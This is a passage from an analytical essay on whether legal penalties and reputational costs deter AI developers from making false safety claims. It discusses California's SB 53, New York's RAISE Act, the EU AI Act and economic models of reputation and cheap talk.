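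The European Union allows much larger fines. *Article 101* of its AI Act lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose these fines for intentional or negligent breaches of the act, and for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to its requests for information. The article doesn't mention false statements to the public, so its most direct effect is on what developers tell the regulator.

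The largest AI developers earn far more than $500 million a year. The table is based on a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, or about $5.7 million an hour. It assumes that the law punishes one lie in four, and it leaves out delay and lost trust.

| Maximum penalty | Time taken to earn it | Largest gain it cancels |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: $1 million | 10.5 minutes | $250,000 |
| RAISE Act, later violation: $3 million | 32 minutes | $750,000 |
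| AI Act: 3% of turnover, or $1.5 billion | 11 days | $375 million |

On the same assumptions, deterring a false safety claim that earned $1 billion would take a penalty of $4 billion, or 4,000 times SB 53's maximum for one violation. SB 53 does not define how to count violations, so a developer that repeats a claim in twenty documents might face a maximum penalty of either $1 million or $20 million.

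Older laws can lead to larger penalties. State consumer-protection statutes prohibit deceptive claims to customers, and their penalties are small per violation but can add up. In a 1973 case about encyclopedia salesmen, the California Supreme Court counted one violation for each person they had misled. If a court did the same for an AI company that misled 400,000 customers, penalties of $2,500 per customer would total $1 billion.

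A company that offers shares to the US public also takes on liability for its prospectus. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, included a materially false statement or left out a material fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They do not have to prove intent to deceive. They can recover their losses, up to the offering price, except for any part that the company shows had another cause. If a company sold $50 billion of shares and news that a safety claim was false cut their price by 10%, it could owe $5 billion. This rule would cover any safety claims in the prospectus that Anthropic uses to sell its shares.

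### Which claims a court can judge

Pieces Technologies sells AI software that writes clinical notes for hospitals. It advertised that its products made fewer than one "severe hallucination" (a seriously incorrect or misleading output) per 100,000. The Texas Attorney General investigated and announced in September 2024 that such figures were likely inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals.

Pieces settled, so no court ruled on who was right. According to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), for five years the company must either explain what its accuracy figures mean and how it calculates them, or have an independent auditor support them. Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, but the settlement included none, the National Law Review reports. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and told the HIPAA Journal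 that it believed it had stated the rate accurately.

The case still shows why a numerical claim is open to legal challenge. According to Healthcare Dive, Pieces selects clinical summaries at random, and a second AI system compares them with medical records and flags possible severe errors for a physician to review. An outside expert could repeat this check. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, a sample of 30,000 summaries would contain three severe errors on average, whereas the advertised rate implies at most 0.3. Confirming the claim would take much more work, because an auditor would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to be 95% confident that the claim was true. Both sides would also have to agree on what counts as severe, which is why the duty to explain the figures matters.

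Vaguer statements are much harder to challenge. The health insurer Cigna said that it had policies and procedures for complying with applicable rules. Regulators later found serious failures in its plans for Medicare, the federal health program for older people, and barred it from enrolling new members in them. Investors sued, but in *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a US appeals court upheld the dismissal of their suit, holding that the company's statements were too general for a reasonable investor to rely on. An AI developer that says only that it has strong safeguards could make the same defense.

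Predictions are hard to challenge too. US securities law protects many forward-looking statements by listed companies if the statements come with meaningful warnings, or if investors cannot prove that the company knew they were false. This protection does not cover initial public offerings. A sincere opinion that turns out to be wrong is generally not a false statement of fact, although it can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about the basis for the opinion.

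Courts can best judge claims about what a developer has already done, such as how many outside testers it used, what a test found, or whether two people had to approve access to a model's weights. They would have more trouble judging a claim that a future model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but they could still ask whether the developer believed the claim and had run the tests it cited.

### Errors, costs and companies that cannot pay

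Courts sometimes punish the wrong company. Suppose a developer can install security controls for 10 or save the money and falsely claim to have them. A court penalizes it with probability a if the controls are missing and with probability e if they are in place. The developer saves 10 by lying but raises its expected penalty by (a − e) · F, so the penalty that deters the lie is

**F = 10 / (a − e)**

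If a is 25% and the court never punishes an honest developer, a penalty of 40 is enough. If the court punishes honest developers 15% of the time, the penalty must be 100, and an honest developer pays 15 on average. That developer would do better to say nothing about its controls unless the claim brought in business worth more than 15.

Good-faith exceptions like California's are one answer. They also let some liars escape by saying that they believed their own claims, but they may still be worthwhile. If an exception reduced e from 15% to 5% and a from 25% to 20%, the necessary penalty would fall from 100 to about 67, and the average cost to an honest developer from 15 to about 3. Since the statement must also have been reasonable, a developer has a reason to run tests before making a claim and to keep the results.

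The high legal costs that Polinsky and Shavell estimated are a more general objection to liability. Their estimate comes from injury claims, in which large numbers of people sue separately. SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave enforcement to an Attorney General, which should mean far fewer cases. But an office with a limited budget may bring too few, and each case it fails to bring lowers q.

Fluet and Mungan find that punishing very few lies with enormous penalties is inefficient when imposing those penalties is costly to society, because rare verdicts do less damage to reputations.

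Enormous penalties also fail to deter companies that are judgment-proof, meaning that their assets are too small to pay the penalty in full. Suppose a developer has assets of 30 and gains 10 from a lie, and courts punish one lie in four. Offsetting the gain would take a penalty of 40, but the developer can lose at most 30, or 7.5 on average, so it still profits from lying. A struggling start-up may have few assets and little expectation of surviving long enough to need a good reputation. Neither sanction then deters it, because it has little for a court to collect and little reason to protect its reputation.

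Even the richest developer could be unable to pay for a catastrophe. However, a penalty for a false statement only has to cancel the gain from the lie, which may be much smaller than the harm, and the state can impose it before anyone is hurt. If audits and protected whistleblowers raised the share of lies punished from one in four to one in two, a penalty of 20 would be enough, and the developer with assets of 30 could pay it. Lawmakers can also require developers to carry insurance, or make executives personally liable for statements they know are false.

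### The temptation to say less

A company can avoid liability for false statements by making fewer or vaguer statements. Customers then lose accurate information along with the false claims. AI companies may conclude from the Texas settlement that stating an exact error rate risks an investigation that calling a product "highly accurate" would not.

Customers can limit this effect by drawing conclusions from what a company leaves out. If the law punishes false precise claims, a developer with good test results can publish them and be believed, while one with bad results must either stay vague or lie and risk a penalty. Customers can then treat vagueness as a bad sign. This inference is weaker when careful developers also have a reason to withhold information, as they do with the details of their security.

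The AI laws address silence by requiring some disclosures. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require the largest developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The summary must include the results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The maximum penalty for failing to publish is the same as for making a false statement.

Compulsory disclosures can still be vague. California requires a framework that describes how a developer "approaches" each subject on a list, while New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. New York's wording makes it easier for a court to judge whether a developer has complied. But both states ask only for summaries of the test results, and both allow developers to black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national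 security. Developers must explain what type of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it.

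## The case for combining them: how liability changes reputational penalties

Several economists and legal scholars think that a change in the law also changes how much trust a liar loses and how often. The inequality for when a lie is not worth telling leaves out this effect, because it adds lost trust to the legal penalty as if neither affected the other. These scholars therefore think a lawmaker would go wrong by estimating how much trust a liar stands to lose and setting a penalty to supply the rest of the deterrence needed.

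Two sanctions are substitutes if more of one reduces the need for the other, and complements if more of one makes the other work better. Legal liability and reputation can be both at once.

### Information from lawsuits

Shapira (2016), in *Reputation Through Litigation*, argues that markets judge corporate misconduct badly on their own. Customers and investors seldom know what happened inside a company, and they give too much weight to the most vivid information. News outlets and campaign groups play to their audiences' biases because they need readers and donors. The company looks for scapegoats and tries to obscure what happened. As a result, people abandon some sound companies and keep dealing with some bad ones.

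A lawsuit or an official investigation then provides what Shapira calls a second opinion. Suppose thieves steal an AI model from a developer that claimed to have strict access controls. The theft alone doesn't show whether one engineer broke the rules once or executives knew the controls had never existed. Internal emails uncovered by the lawsuit or investigation might show what managers knew and when. Litigation can also change opinions without uncovering anything new, because court documents give reporters quotable material and make the facts harder to dispute.

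Baker and Choi (2015), in *Contract's Role in Relational Contract*, describe the problem as customers punishing a company for a bad result that was not its fault. A court can reduce these mistakes. Suppose one developer in five has lied about its security, and thieves steal a model from half of the liars and a tenth of the honest developers. After a theft, the chance that the developer lied is about 56%, so customers who leave are wrong almost half the time. If a court then examines each theft and reaches the right answer nine times in ten, the chance that the developer lied rises to 92% when the court finds that it did, and falls to 12% when the court clears it.

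Court findings make the loss of customers a better deterrent. If customers leave after every theft, lying raises a developer's chance of losing them from 10% to 50%. To cancel a gain of 10 from lying, the developer has to lose 25 when they leave, and an honest developer loses 2.5 on average through bad luck. If customers leave only after a court finds that the developer lied, lying raises the chance from 1% to 45%. A loss of about 23 is then enough, and an honest developer loses only about 0.2 on average.

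Shapira also uses the information from lawsuits to answer Polinsky and Shavell's case for relying on reputation. Suppose a lie earns 10, and exposure after a year loses the liar trust worth 30. With a 40% chance of exposure, the expected loss is 10.8 after discounting for the year's delay, which is enough to deter the lie. But if a quarter of the exposures came from lawsuits, abolishing liability would lower the chance of exposure to 30% and the expected loss to 8.1, making the lie profitable.

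News of a court's decision can also reach people who had no part in the dispute. Jackson and Xing (2019), in *The Complementarity between Community and Government in Enforcing Norms and Contracts*, model people who trade both within their community and on a wider market. When a court convicts someone of cheating on the market, the community ostracizes that person, which strengthens the incentive to deal honestly with strangers.

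Shapira finds that the course of a lawsuit affects reputations more than its result does. He also finds that companies sometimes gain control of the story and that a judge's scorn can even help the defendant, so he doesn't claim that every lawsuit improves the public's judgment. He draws on existing statistical studies, case studies, and interviews with litigators, crisis consultants and business journalists. This evidence makes his account plausible, but it doesn't measure how much of a typical reputational loss comes from the legal process.

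The effect of a lawsuit on a company's reputation also depends on whether the case produces a public finding. Because Pieces Technologies settled with Texas, hospitals never learned whether its claimed error rate was accurate. A company that fears for its reputation has more reason to settle before damaging documents come out. Iacobucci cites Baker and Malani's (2011) suggestion that a trial process that discourages settlement may benefit society by publicizing possible wrongs. Shapira similarly wants lawmakers to consider the information lost when they make it harder for plaintiffs to get past the first stage of a lawsuit.

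### Using courts to direct the customers' response

Baker and Choi started from a puzzle about contracts. In the 1960s, business executives told the legal scholar Stewart Macaulay that they rarely looked at their written agreements with long-term partners and kept their promises because they wanted future business. Yet companies pay lawyers to negotiate long contracts, often with vague terms such as a duty to use "best efforts".

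They argue that best-efforts terms make a judge or arbitrator examine how a company behaved. If a contract only promised a result, a ruling would show that the result was bad, which the customer already knew. A ruling on best efforts also shows whether the company tried. Other customers can then leave companies that didn't try and stay with those that were unlucky.

*Crowding In*, an earlier paper by the same two scholars, makes the same case. According to its abstract, as reproduced by Public Citizen, the most effective arrangement will often keep legal penalties low, to avoid attracting too many lawsuits, and let lost business make up the shortfall. In the earlier example, the firm had to lose 10 per bad item before it would make an effort, and damages of 12 left its loss 2.8 short. Customers could make up the difference by taking their business elsewhere. If the firm makes a profit of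 3 per sale, this would take a little under one lost sale per bad item, compared with more than three if there were no damages.

Here the sanctions are substitutes, because the damages replace more than two lost sales per bad item. They are also complements if the lawsuits help customers decide when to leave. But combining them isn't always the cheapest choice. Baker and Choi stress in their 2018 article that higher damages can add deterrence cheaply, which is a reason to rely more on the courts. In their 2015 article, they also allow for cases where $100 of deterrence takes more than $100 of legal spending. Customers and firms then do better to rely more on the threat of lost business.

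The good-faith exceptions in SB 53 and the RAISE Act could work like a best-efforts clause. To rule against a developer, a court would have to reject the developer's claim that it acted reasonably or in good faith. Customers would learn that the statement was wrong and that the court had rejected this defense, so the ruling would do more damage to the developer's reputation.

### Making lost trade less wasteful

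Liability can reduce the amount of trade customers have to withhold, even if they never hear about a verdict. In *Product Liability versus Reputation* (2016), Juan José Ganuza, Fernando Gómez and Marta Robles model customers who punish a firm after an accident by refusing to buy from it, which means they also go without purchases they would have valued. If the firm expects to pay damages as well, a milder boycott is enough to make it careful.

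Some types of liability reduce the cost of reputational punishment more than others. Under strict liability, a firm pays for every accident, even if it was careful. Under negligence, it pays only if a court finds that it wasn't careful enough. Ganuza and colleagues find that negligence reduces the cost more, and that court errors weaken the effect.

A variation on the earlier example shows why. Effort again costs the firm 4 per item and cuts the chance of a bad item from 50% to 10%. Suppose the law limits damages to 6, every customer with a bad item sues, and lawsuits cost nothing.

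Under strict liability, a careless firm pays 3 per item on average and a careful one pays 0.6. The difference of 2.4 provides part of the incentive to make the effort, and lost trade has to provide the other 1.6. Since effort prevents four bad items in ten, each bad item must cost the firm 4 in lost trade. Under negligence with an accurate court, the careful firm pays nothing, so the difference is the full 3 and each bad item has to cost only 2.5 in lost trade. The last column shows the trade a careful firm still loses because a tenth of its items are bad.

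| Legal rule | Incentive from damages, per item | Lost trade needed per bad item | Trade lost by a careful firm, per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 0 | 10.0 | 1.00 |
| Strict liability | 2.40 | 4.0 | 0.40 |
| Negligence, court always right | 3.00 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Negligence, court wrong 10% of the time | 2.64 | 3.4 | 0.34 |
| Negligence, court wrong 25% of the time | 2.10 | 4.8 | 0.48 |

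A negligence rule loses its advantage when the court is wrong about the firm's effort more than about 17% of the time, because the court then lets off too many careless firms and holds too many careful ones liable. But even a court that is wrong a quarter of the time halves the trade a careful firm loses.

Iacobucci objected that an earlier version of this argument treats reputational punishment as a burden on the people who impose it. Customers who stop buying out of self-interest avoid bad purchases, so the lost trade isn't all waste. The objection has less force when an accident is weak evidence of dishonesty, because customers may then leave an honest developer who was unlucky, which harms them as well as the developer, whatever their reason for leaving.

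### What customers infer from a lie or an honest report

In Iacobucci's basic model, customers always see misconduct, so they don't need lawsuits to learn about it. The law still affects reputations because the size of the legal penalty changes which companies lie.

Suppose 60% of developers would gain 1 from a false safety claim, 30% would gain 5 and 10% would gain 15. A developer gains more from lying if real precautions would cost it more, and a developer with higher costs is also more likely to skip precautions where no law applies. Customers therefore treat a large gain as a bad sign. They can see whether a developer lied, but not how much it stood to gain.

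If the expected legal penalty for a lie is 3, the first group reports honestly and the other two lie, so every honest report comes from a developer of the best kind. If the expected penalty is 10, the middle group reports honestly too. Only the worst tenth of developers then lie, but just two thirds of the honest reporters are of the best kind.

| Expected penalty | Share that lies | Liars' average gain from lying | Honest reporters' average gain if they lied | Gap |
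|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40% | 7.5 | 1.0 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 10% | 15.0 | 2.3 | 12.7 |

With the higher penalty, customers learn more from a lie and less from an honest report. A developer deciding whether to lie compares how customers would see it afterward with how they would see it if it told the truth, so the reputational sanction depends on the gap between the two. The higher penalty nearly doubles this gap. If each unit of the gap costs a liar 0.2 in lost business, the loss rises from 1.3 to about 2.5. Neither amount is large enough to change which groups lie.

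The gap can also shrink. Suppose instead that only 10% of developers gain 1, while 30% gain 11 and 60% gain 15. With a penalty of 3, only the first group is honest, and the gap is 12.7. A penalty of 12 makes the middle group honest too, so an honest report is no longer a sign of an exceptionally good developer. The gap falls to 6.5, and a liar loses about half as much trust as before.

Iacobucci finds similar reversals within a single market. In his model with only good and bad firms, if there is no fine and customers expect every firm to break the law, none complies, so a violation reveals little. A moderate fine makes the good firms comply, and a violation then identifies a bad one. A very high fine makes even bad firms comply, so customers can no longer tell which firms are good and reward a clean record less. As the fine increases, the reputational sanction therefore rises and then falls.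 If firms' compliance costs follow a bell-shaped distribution, it falls and then rises.

This makes choosing a penalty harder for lawmakers than it would be if deterrence were their only aim. In the first example, a penalty of 10 prevents more lies, but a penalty of 3 lets customers identify every developer of the best kind. A customer choosing a developer for work that no law covers might prefer the lower penalty. Iacobucci points out that one penalty can't in general produce both the best deterrence and the best information. The information also isn't always valuable to society, because sometimes it only lets a good firm charge the same customer a higher price.

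Iacobucci's theory is hard to test because it allows the reputational sanction to rise or fall. He cites research by Armour and colleagues that found little connection between the size of fines and the reputational losses that followed. He considers this consistent with his argument because companies respond to the penalty they expect, which may differ greatly from the one a regulator eventually imposes. Because the theory fits almost any result, it gives lawmakers little guidance without good estimates of what different developers gain by lying.

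### The chance of conviction and the stigma it carries

If customers learn about lies only from the courts, a developer with a clean record may be honest or may have lied without being convicted. Fluet and Mungan show that the stigma of a conviction therefore depends on how often the courts convict.

In the first example, 60 of 100 developers are honest and 40 are liars. If the courts convict a tenth of the liars, the other 36 still have clean records. The average developer with a clean record would then gain 3.4 from lying, only 4.1 less than the 7.5 a convicted liar would gain. If the courts convict half of the liars, 20 still have clean records, the average gain among developers with clean records falls to 2.6, and the difference rises to 4.9. If the courts convict every liar, the difference reaches 6.5, the full gap between liars and honest developers.

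Fluet and Mungan's general formula, in slightly different symbols, is

**S = G · n / [1 − c(1 − n)]**

where S is the stigma of a conviction, n is the share of developers that are honest, c is the chance that a lie leads to a conviction, and G is the gap between liars and honest developers. If the share of liars stays the same, S increases with c.

Raising the chance of conviction, c, from 10% to 50% multiplies the expected fine by five. It multiplies the expected stigma by six, because convictions become more frequent and each one is more damaging. Raising the fine fivefold would not increase the expected stigma if the same developers went on lying. This is why, in the model, increasing the chance of conviction deters more than increasing the fine by the same proportion. If convictions are rare and the stigma of each is worth twice the fine, a 1% increase in the chance of conviction deters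 about as much as a 3% increase in the fine.

This could matter a lot for AI developers, because the fines available under state law are small compared with the business some of them could lose. California may achieve more by investigating more safety claims than by raising SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million. The advantage of certainty is smaller when few developers lie. If 90% were honest, people would already expect a developer with a clean record to be honest, and raising c from 10% to 50% would increase the stigma of each conviction by only about 4%. Fluet and Mungan find that once the law deters most offenders, the cheapest way to deter still more is to raise the fine and spend less on detection.

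In their model, a public conviction can create a reputational penalty even with no fine, if some people would obey the law anyway and the finding separates offenders from them. Such a symbolic sanction can be the best policy when punishment is very costly to impose and the harm is modest compared with what offenders gain. But if every developer would lie without a legal penalty, a finding with no fine would have no effect, because customers would know that the convicted developer was no worse than the rest.

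By contrast, Alon Harel and Alon Klement argue in *The Economics of Stigma* (2007) that more detection of crime may reduce stigmatization. Customers can easily avoid convicted suppliers if one in twenty has a conviction, but they may have to keep dealing with them if half do. Only a handful of companies are at the frontier of AI, so customers might have few alternatives after two or three convictions.

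### Subtracting lost trust from the penalty

Robert Cooter and Ariel Porat argued in *Should Courts Deduct Nonlegal Sanctions from Damages?* (2001) that damages should take a wrongdoer's reputational losses into account. If a lie causes harm of 4 and the liar loses trust worth 2.5, damages of 4 bring the liar's total loss to 6.5. A company that stands to lose more than the harm it causes may become too cautious and withhold useful statements. Deducting the lost trust would reduce damages to 1.5, but people harmed by the lie would then receive less compensation.

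Iacobucci replies that deducting the loss of trust from the legal penalty also reduces the loss of trust. In the first example, where a liar loses 0.2 for each unit of the gap, an expected penalty of 4 deters the middle group and leaves the worst developers with a loss of trust worth about 2.5, for a total of about 6.5. If a lawmaker who wants a total of 4 cuts the penalty to 1.5, the middle group starts to lie, because it gains 5 from lying. The gap then shrinks, the loss of trust falls to 1.3, and the total is only 2.8.

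The lawmaker could still correct the mistake by setting the penalty at 2.7, which would restore the total to 4 as long as customers continued to expect the middle group to lie. The interaction therefore makes the calculation harder, but a lawmaker who cares only about the total and can change the penalty freely can still reach the target. *A generalized model for reputational sanctions and the (ir)relevance of the interactions* (Mungan, 2016) examines when the interaction matters. The interaction matters more if a statute limits the penalty, if imposing penalties is costly, or if lawmakers also want customers to be able to tell honest developers from the rest.

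### When a legal penalty replaces distrust

A legal penalty can also weaken the reputational one. In *Pricing Compliance*, Brewster (2013) argues that a system for resolving disputes under an international agreement can put a price on breaking the agreement if it specifies remedies. Other governments may then see a government that pays the price as having used an option the agreement gave it, and governments may design the system with that in mind. Scholars usually assume instead that a dispute system makes breaking a treaty more damaging to a government's reputation.

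An AI developer might hope to get the same result by paying a known fine and announcing that the matter was closed. But a government that openly breaks a trade rule and accepts the remedy has deceived nobody. A customer who learns that a developer lied about its access controls has reason to doubt its other claims, even after the developer pays the fine. A fine is more likely to replace distrust when the breach is technical, such as publishing a revised framework a week late. Liability can also make reports less useful by making the people who write them too cautious, as may have happened to credit ratings after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 increased rating agencies' legal exposure.

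Liability can strengthen reputation or merely substitute for it, depending largely on what customers could see without the law. If they could immediately see every lie, a court ruling would give them no new information. A legal penalty could still change which developers lie, and the resulting loss of trust could grow or shrink. If customers saw only an ambiguous sign of a lie, such as a theft, an accurate public ruling would make their response fairer and more effective. A secret settlement would help them little, and an unreliable court could make their response worse.

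Reputation is useful partly because lawsuits are expensive, statutes cap penalties and companies have limited assets. If courts could impose unlimited damages at no cost, and companies could always pay them, legal liability alone could deter every detectable lie.

Customers must also care about what the court finds. Iacobucci cites several studies that found large informal losses only when a company had wronged the people it traded with. A stolen AI model might mainly hurt strangers, so satisfied customers might stay. They have more reason to leave if the court finds that the developer lied to them about its security, since they relied on its word when they bought the product.

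## Whether wanting to look honest produces honest reports

An audience can only reward what looks honest or competent, and a truthful report sometimes appears to be neither. A company that cares about future trust may therefore misreport, even if the audience always learns the facts afterward. This weakens the case for reputation, which assumes that a company earns trust by telling the truth.

### An honest advisor who avoids sounding biased

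Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, studied an advisor who wants exactly what her audience wants but has to share the profession with others who don't. In one of his examples, she tells an investor how much to put into a risky asset. An honest advisor wants the investor to do well. A biased one wants him to invest as much as possible, perhaps because she has stock to unload. The model has four steps:

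1. The asset is equally likely to turn out good or bad. The advisor gets private news about it, which is right more than half the time but not always.
2. She says "buy" or "don't buy". The investor knows only the chance that she is honest. He invests a share of his money equal to the probability he now gives to the asset being good.
3. Everyone sees how the asset did, and the investor revises his view of the advisor.
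4. The same thing happens once more with a new asset.

Neither advisor has a reputation to protect in the second round, so the honest one reports her news and the biased one says "buy" whatever her news is. The investor acts more strongly on a "buy" if he thinks the advisor is probably honest. Both advisors therefore want him to trust them when the second round begins, but the honest advisor wants this only so that he will follow her good advice.

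Suppose the honest advisor also reports truthfully in the first round. The biased advisor must then say "buy" more often than the honest one, because otherwise she would lose no trust by saying it and would say it every time. So "buy" always lowers the investor's trust, even when it turns out to be right.

For example, if half of advisors are honest, advisors' private information is right 75% of the time, and a biased advisor cares equally about the two rounds, the biased advisor says "buy" every time.

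| First-round advice | How the asset did | Investor's confidence that the advisor is honest |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't buy" | Well or badly | 100% |
| "Buy" | Well | 43% |
| "Buy" | Badly | 20% |

An honest advisor with good news thinks the investor should put 75% of his money into an asset. He will put in 58% if she says "buy" and 25% if she says "don't buy". Morris measures the investor's loss by the square of the gap between what he invested and what he should have invested with hindsight (1 for a good asset, 0 for a bad one). Telling the truth reduces his loss on the first decision by 0.222. Lying wins his full trust, but this reduces his loss on the second decision by only about 0.019. She therefore tells the truth if the decisions are equally important to her, and starts to lie if the second is more than about 12 times as important as the first.

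The honest advisor's lies change what the biased advisor does. Suppose the honest advisor suppresses half of her good news. The investor would put in 55% after a "buy" and 42% after a "don't buy", so saying "buy" gets the biased advisor only 0.13 more investment now. It also loses her about 0.22 in the second round, because the investor would trust her less. She does better to say "don't buy" too, so that advice no longer proves anyone honest. Morris proves that if the second decision is important enough to the honest advisor, the only equilibrium left in the first round is babbling, in which the investor learns nothing from the advice, including whether the advisor is honest.

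The result depends on what the biased advisor wants. In Sobel's model, the biased advisor is an enemy who wants the audience to err. The honest advisor therefore has no reason to avoid either answer and can tell the truth without looking like him.

In Morris's model, concern for reputation can make a biased advisor report more truthfully, and the first round of advice can help the investor tell biased advisors from honest ones. But concern for reputation can also make honest advisors hold back truthful advice. Any of these three effects can be the largest, so Morris doesn't conclude that audiences should ignore an advisor's record. His babbling result also applies only when the current decision matters little compared with future ones, which is when losing the information does the least harm.

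### Honest mistakes give liars cover

Imperfect information also protects dishonest insiders. *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets*, by Bénabou and Laroque, extends Sobel's model to insiders who know something about an asset's value but are sometimes mistaken. An opportunistic insider can move the price with a false announcement. In Sobel's model, the first lie reveals an enemy because a friend is never wrong. If friends can be wrong, a false announcement no longer proves that the insider is an enemy, because it might be an honest mistake.

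Suppose investors are 90% confident that an insider is honest, and an honest insider's announcements turn out right 80% of the time. An opportunist mixes truth and lies so that half of his announcements turn out wrong. After one wrong announcement, investors' confidence falls to 78%. Two right ones bring it back to 90%. After ten announcements, five of them wrong, investors would still see about a 50% chance that the insider is honest.

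The insider can therefore mislead the market repeatedly without investors ever becoming certain that he did. Bénabou and Laroque conclude that the law may have to restrict insiders' trading when honesty is hard to check. Unlike the penalties discussed so far, such a rule reduces g, the gain from lying, so nobody has to prove that a particular statement was a lie.

### Experts who want to seem accurate

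Morris's advisor worries about seeming biased. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, consider an expert who has no stake in the audience's decision and wants only to seem well informed. The audience later compares her report with what happened. Reporting exactly what she knows is often not her best way to seem well informed.

In a simple example, an analyst has to predict whether a company's profits will rise or fall. Half of analysts have evidence that is right 90% of the time, and the other half have evidence that is right 50% of the time. Nobody, including the analyst, knows which kind she is, so everyone should expect her evidence to be right 70% of the time. Her audience is already 80% sure that profits will rise.

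If the analyst's evidence points to a fall, the chance of a rise drops from 80% to 63%, so a rise is still more likely. Suppose the audience takes her report at face value. She can then expect it to end up, on average, 34% confident that she is one of the good analysts if she predicts a fall, and 47% if she predicts a rise. So she predicts a rise whatever her evidence is, and the audience, which can work this out, learns nothing. If the audience had started out only 60% sure of a rise, evidence of a fall would have made a fall more likely, and she would have predicted one. In this example, she reports honestly only if the audience's initial confidence in a rise is no higher than the average accuracy of the evidence, 70%.

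Real evidence also comes in degrees, and Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that complete honesty is then impossible except in special cases. In their main examples, the expert is tempted to move her report toward what the audience expects, because an extreme report looks as if it came from poor information. The audience allows for this, and the expert can then convey only part of what she knows. The audience's beliefs are still right on average but less precise than the expert's.

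A companion article, *Professional advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006), works out how much information the expert can convey in one such model. At best she can convey the direction of her evidence but not its strength, and if the audience already has a firm belief, she can convey nothing. Wanting to seem accurate is enough to make her reports coarse, whereas Crawford and Sobel's speaker reports coarsely only because he wants the audience to believe something false.

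Experts who know how good they are have less reason to conform, since better evidence tends to give them stronger views. If the audience expects an overall estimate rather than the raw evidence, these experts may instead be tempted to exaggerate that estimate.

### Why silence can look better than a prediction

Speakers can often choose when or whether to speak. *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk* (Smirnov and Starkov, 2026) models an analyst who may make one prediction before an event. A competent analyst may learn the outcome at some point beforehand, while an incompetent one can only guess. The analyst knows whether he is competent, and he benefits from a good reputation both before and after the event.

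Smirnov and Starkov look for an equilibrium in which competent analysts make a prediction as soon as they know the outcome and otherwise keep quiet. Incompetent analysts must sometimes guess and sometimes keep quiet, because anything that only competent analysts did would earn complete trust and attract imitators. The audience must also reward early correct predictions more than late ones, so that competent analysts have no reason to delay. That larger reward would lead all incompetent analysts to guess early unless waiting also had a benefit. Waiting helps them because an analyst who has said nothing temporarily has a better reputation than one who has just made a prediction.

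In the following example, half of analysts are competent, so each starts with a 50% probability of being competent. An event with two equally likely outcomes comes at the end of the second period. In each period, a competent analyst who doesn't yet know the outcome has a 50% chance of learning it. The value of a reputation rises with the square of the probability that the analyst is competent, so top reputations are worth far more than average ones.

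| Choice | Reputation before the outcome is known | Afterward, if right | Afterward, if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict in period 1 | 49% | 66% | 0% |
| Predict in period 2 | 47% | 64% | 0% |
| Say nothing | 51% after period 1 | 56% | 56% |

An analyst's reputation improves while he stays silent, because incompetent analysts are more likely than competent ones to have already spoken. Anyone who makes a prediction immediately loses some reputation in the hope of gaining more later.

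An incompetent analyst would take the gamble only if there were a large prize for those at the top. Without that prize, predictions can all come on a single date, and making one can improve an analyst's reputation. The result also requires that silence have an innocent explanation: a competent analyst may not have learned anything yet.

### What this could mean for safety claims

None of these models is about AI, so applying them to developers is inference, and it rests on guesses about what audiences suspect.

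If many people suspect AI companies of exaggerating dangers to make their products sound powerful, a sincere developer with worrying but inconclusive test results is like Morris's honest advisor with good news. A warning would make the developer resemble the companies people suspect, even if events later proved the warning right, so the developer may understate the risk. If people instead suspect developers of calling every model safe to sell it, a sincere developer with reassuring results has a reason to overstate the risk, as credit-rating agencies may have done when their legal exposure grew.

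The fear of looking alarmist has worse effects than the fear of looking reckless, because it strengthens a developer's existing commercial reason to understate risk. The fear of looking reckless works against that incentive, so some of the overstatement it causes might only offset the commercial bias.

A developer could fear seeming alarmist to investors and reckless to regulators. Morris considers an honest advisor whom the audience might confuse with either of two advisors biased in opposite directions. The honest advisor can still tell the truth if only two answers are possible, but with a finer scale, reports would cluster in the middle. A developer in that position might describe every model as posing a moderate risk.

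Wanting to seem accurate is most worrying when danger is rare. Suppose everyone is 95% sure that a new model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, and the developer's test gives the right answer 80% of the time. If the test indicates danger, the model is still 83% likely to be harmless. An evaluator who cares only about being proved right will call it harmless. But the chance of danger has risen from 5% to 17%, and a regulator would want to know that.

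Developers may think it safest to say nothing, especially since liability for false statements already gives them a reason to be vague. A developer that publishes no test result can't be wrong about it, and outsiders may assume that it is still investigating. California and New York weaken that excuse by requiring the largest developers to provide summaries of their risk assessments, because outsiders then know that those developers have results.

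### Which distortions have a remedy

In reputation's defense, the honest advisor in the numerical example lies only if the future is about 12 times as important to her as the present. But a company with a long future could pass that threshold. If it faces an equally important decision every year, the later decisions together are worth nine times the current one when δ is 0.9 and 19 times when δ is 0.95. The threshold may not carry over from two rounds to many, though. An advisor with many rounds ahead can earn trust slowly by being honest, so she gains less from a lie that earns it quickly. Morris finds that a longer relationship has mixed effects, and he reports an example in which even an extremely patient honest advisor can't convey anything.

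The defenders also hope for better information, but the audience needs to learn what the speaker knew. In Morris's model everyone already sees the outcomes, so learning more about them would change nothing. Morris shows that concern for reputation could keep the advisor honest if her news were always right, or if she could prove afterward what it had been. In either case, investors could also tell whether Bénabou and Laroque's insider had lied or made a mistake. An AI developer could offer this kind of proof by publishing raw test results, or giving them to an auditor, before making any claim about them. Court orders for internal documents also provide it, but only after somebody has sued.

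More accurate tests make experts who want to seem accurate more likely to report honestly. In the profits example, if the evidence were right 85% of the time on average instead of 70%, the analyst would report a likely fall even to an audience 80% sure of a rise.

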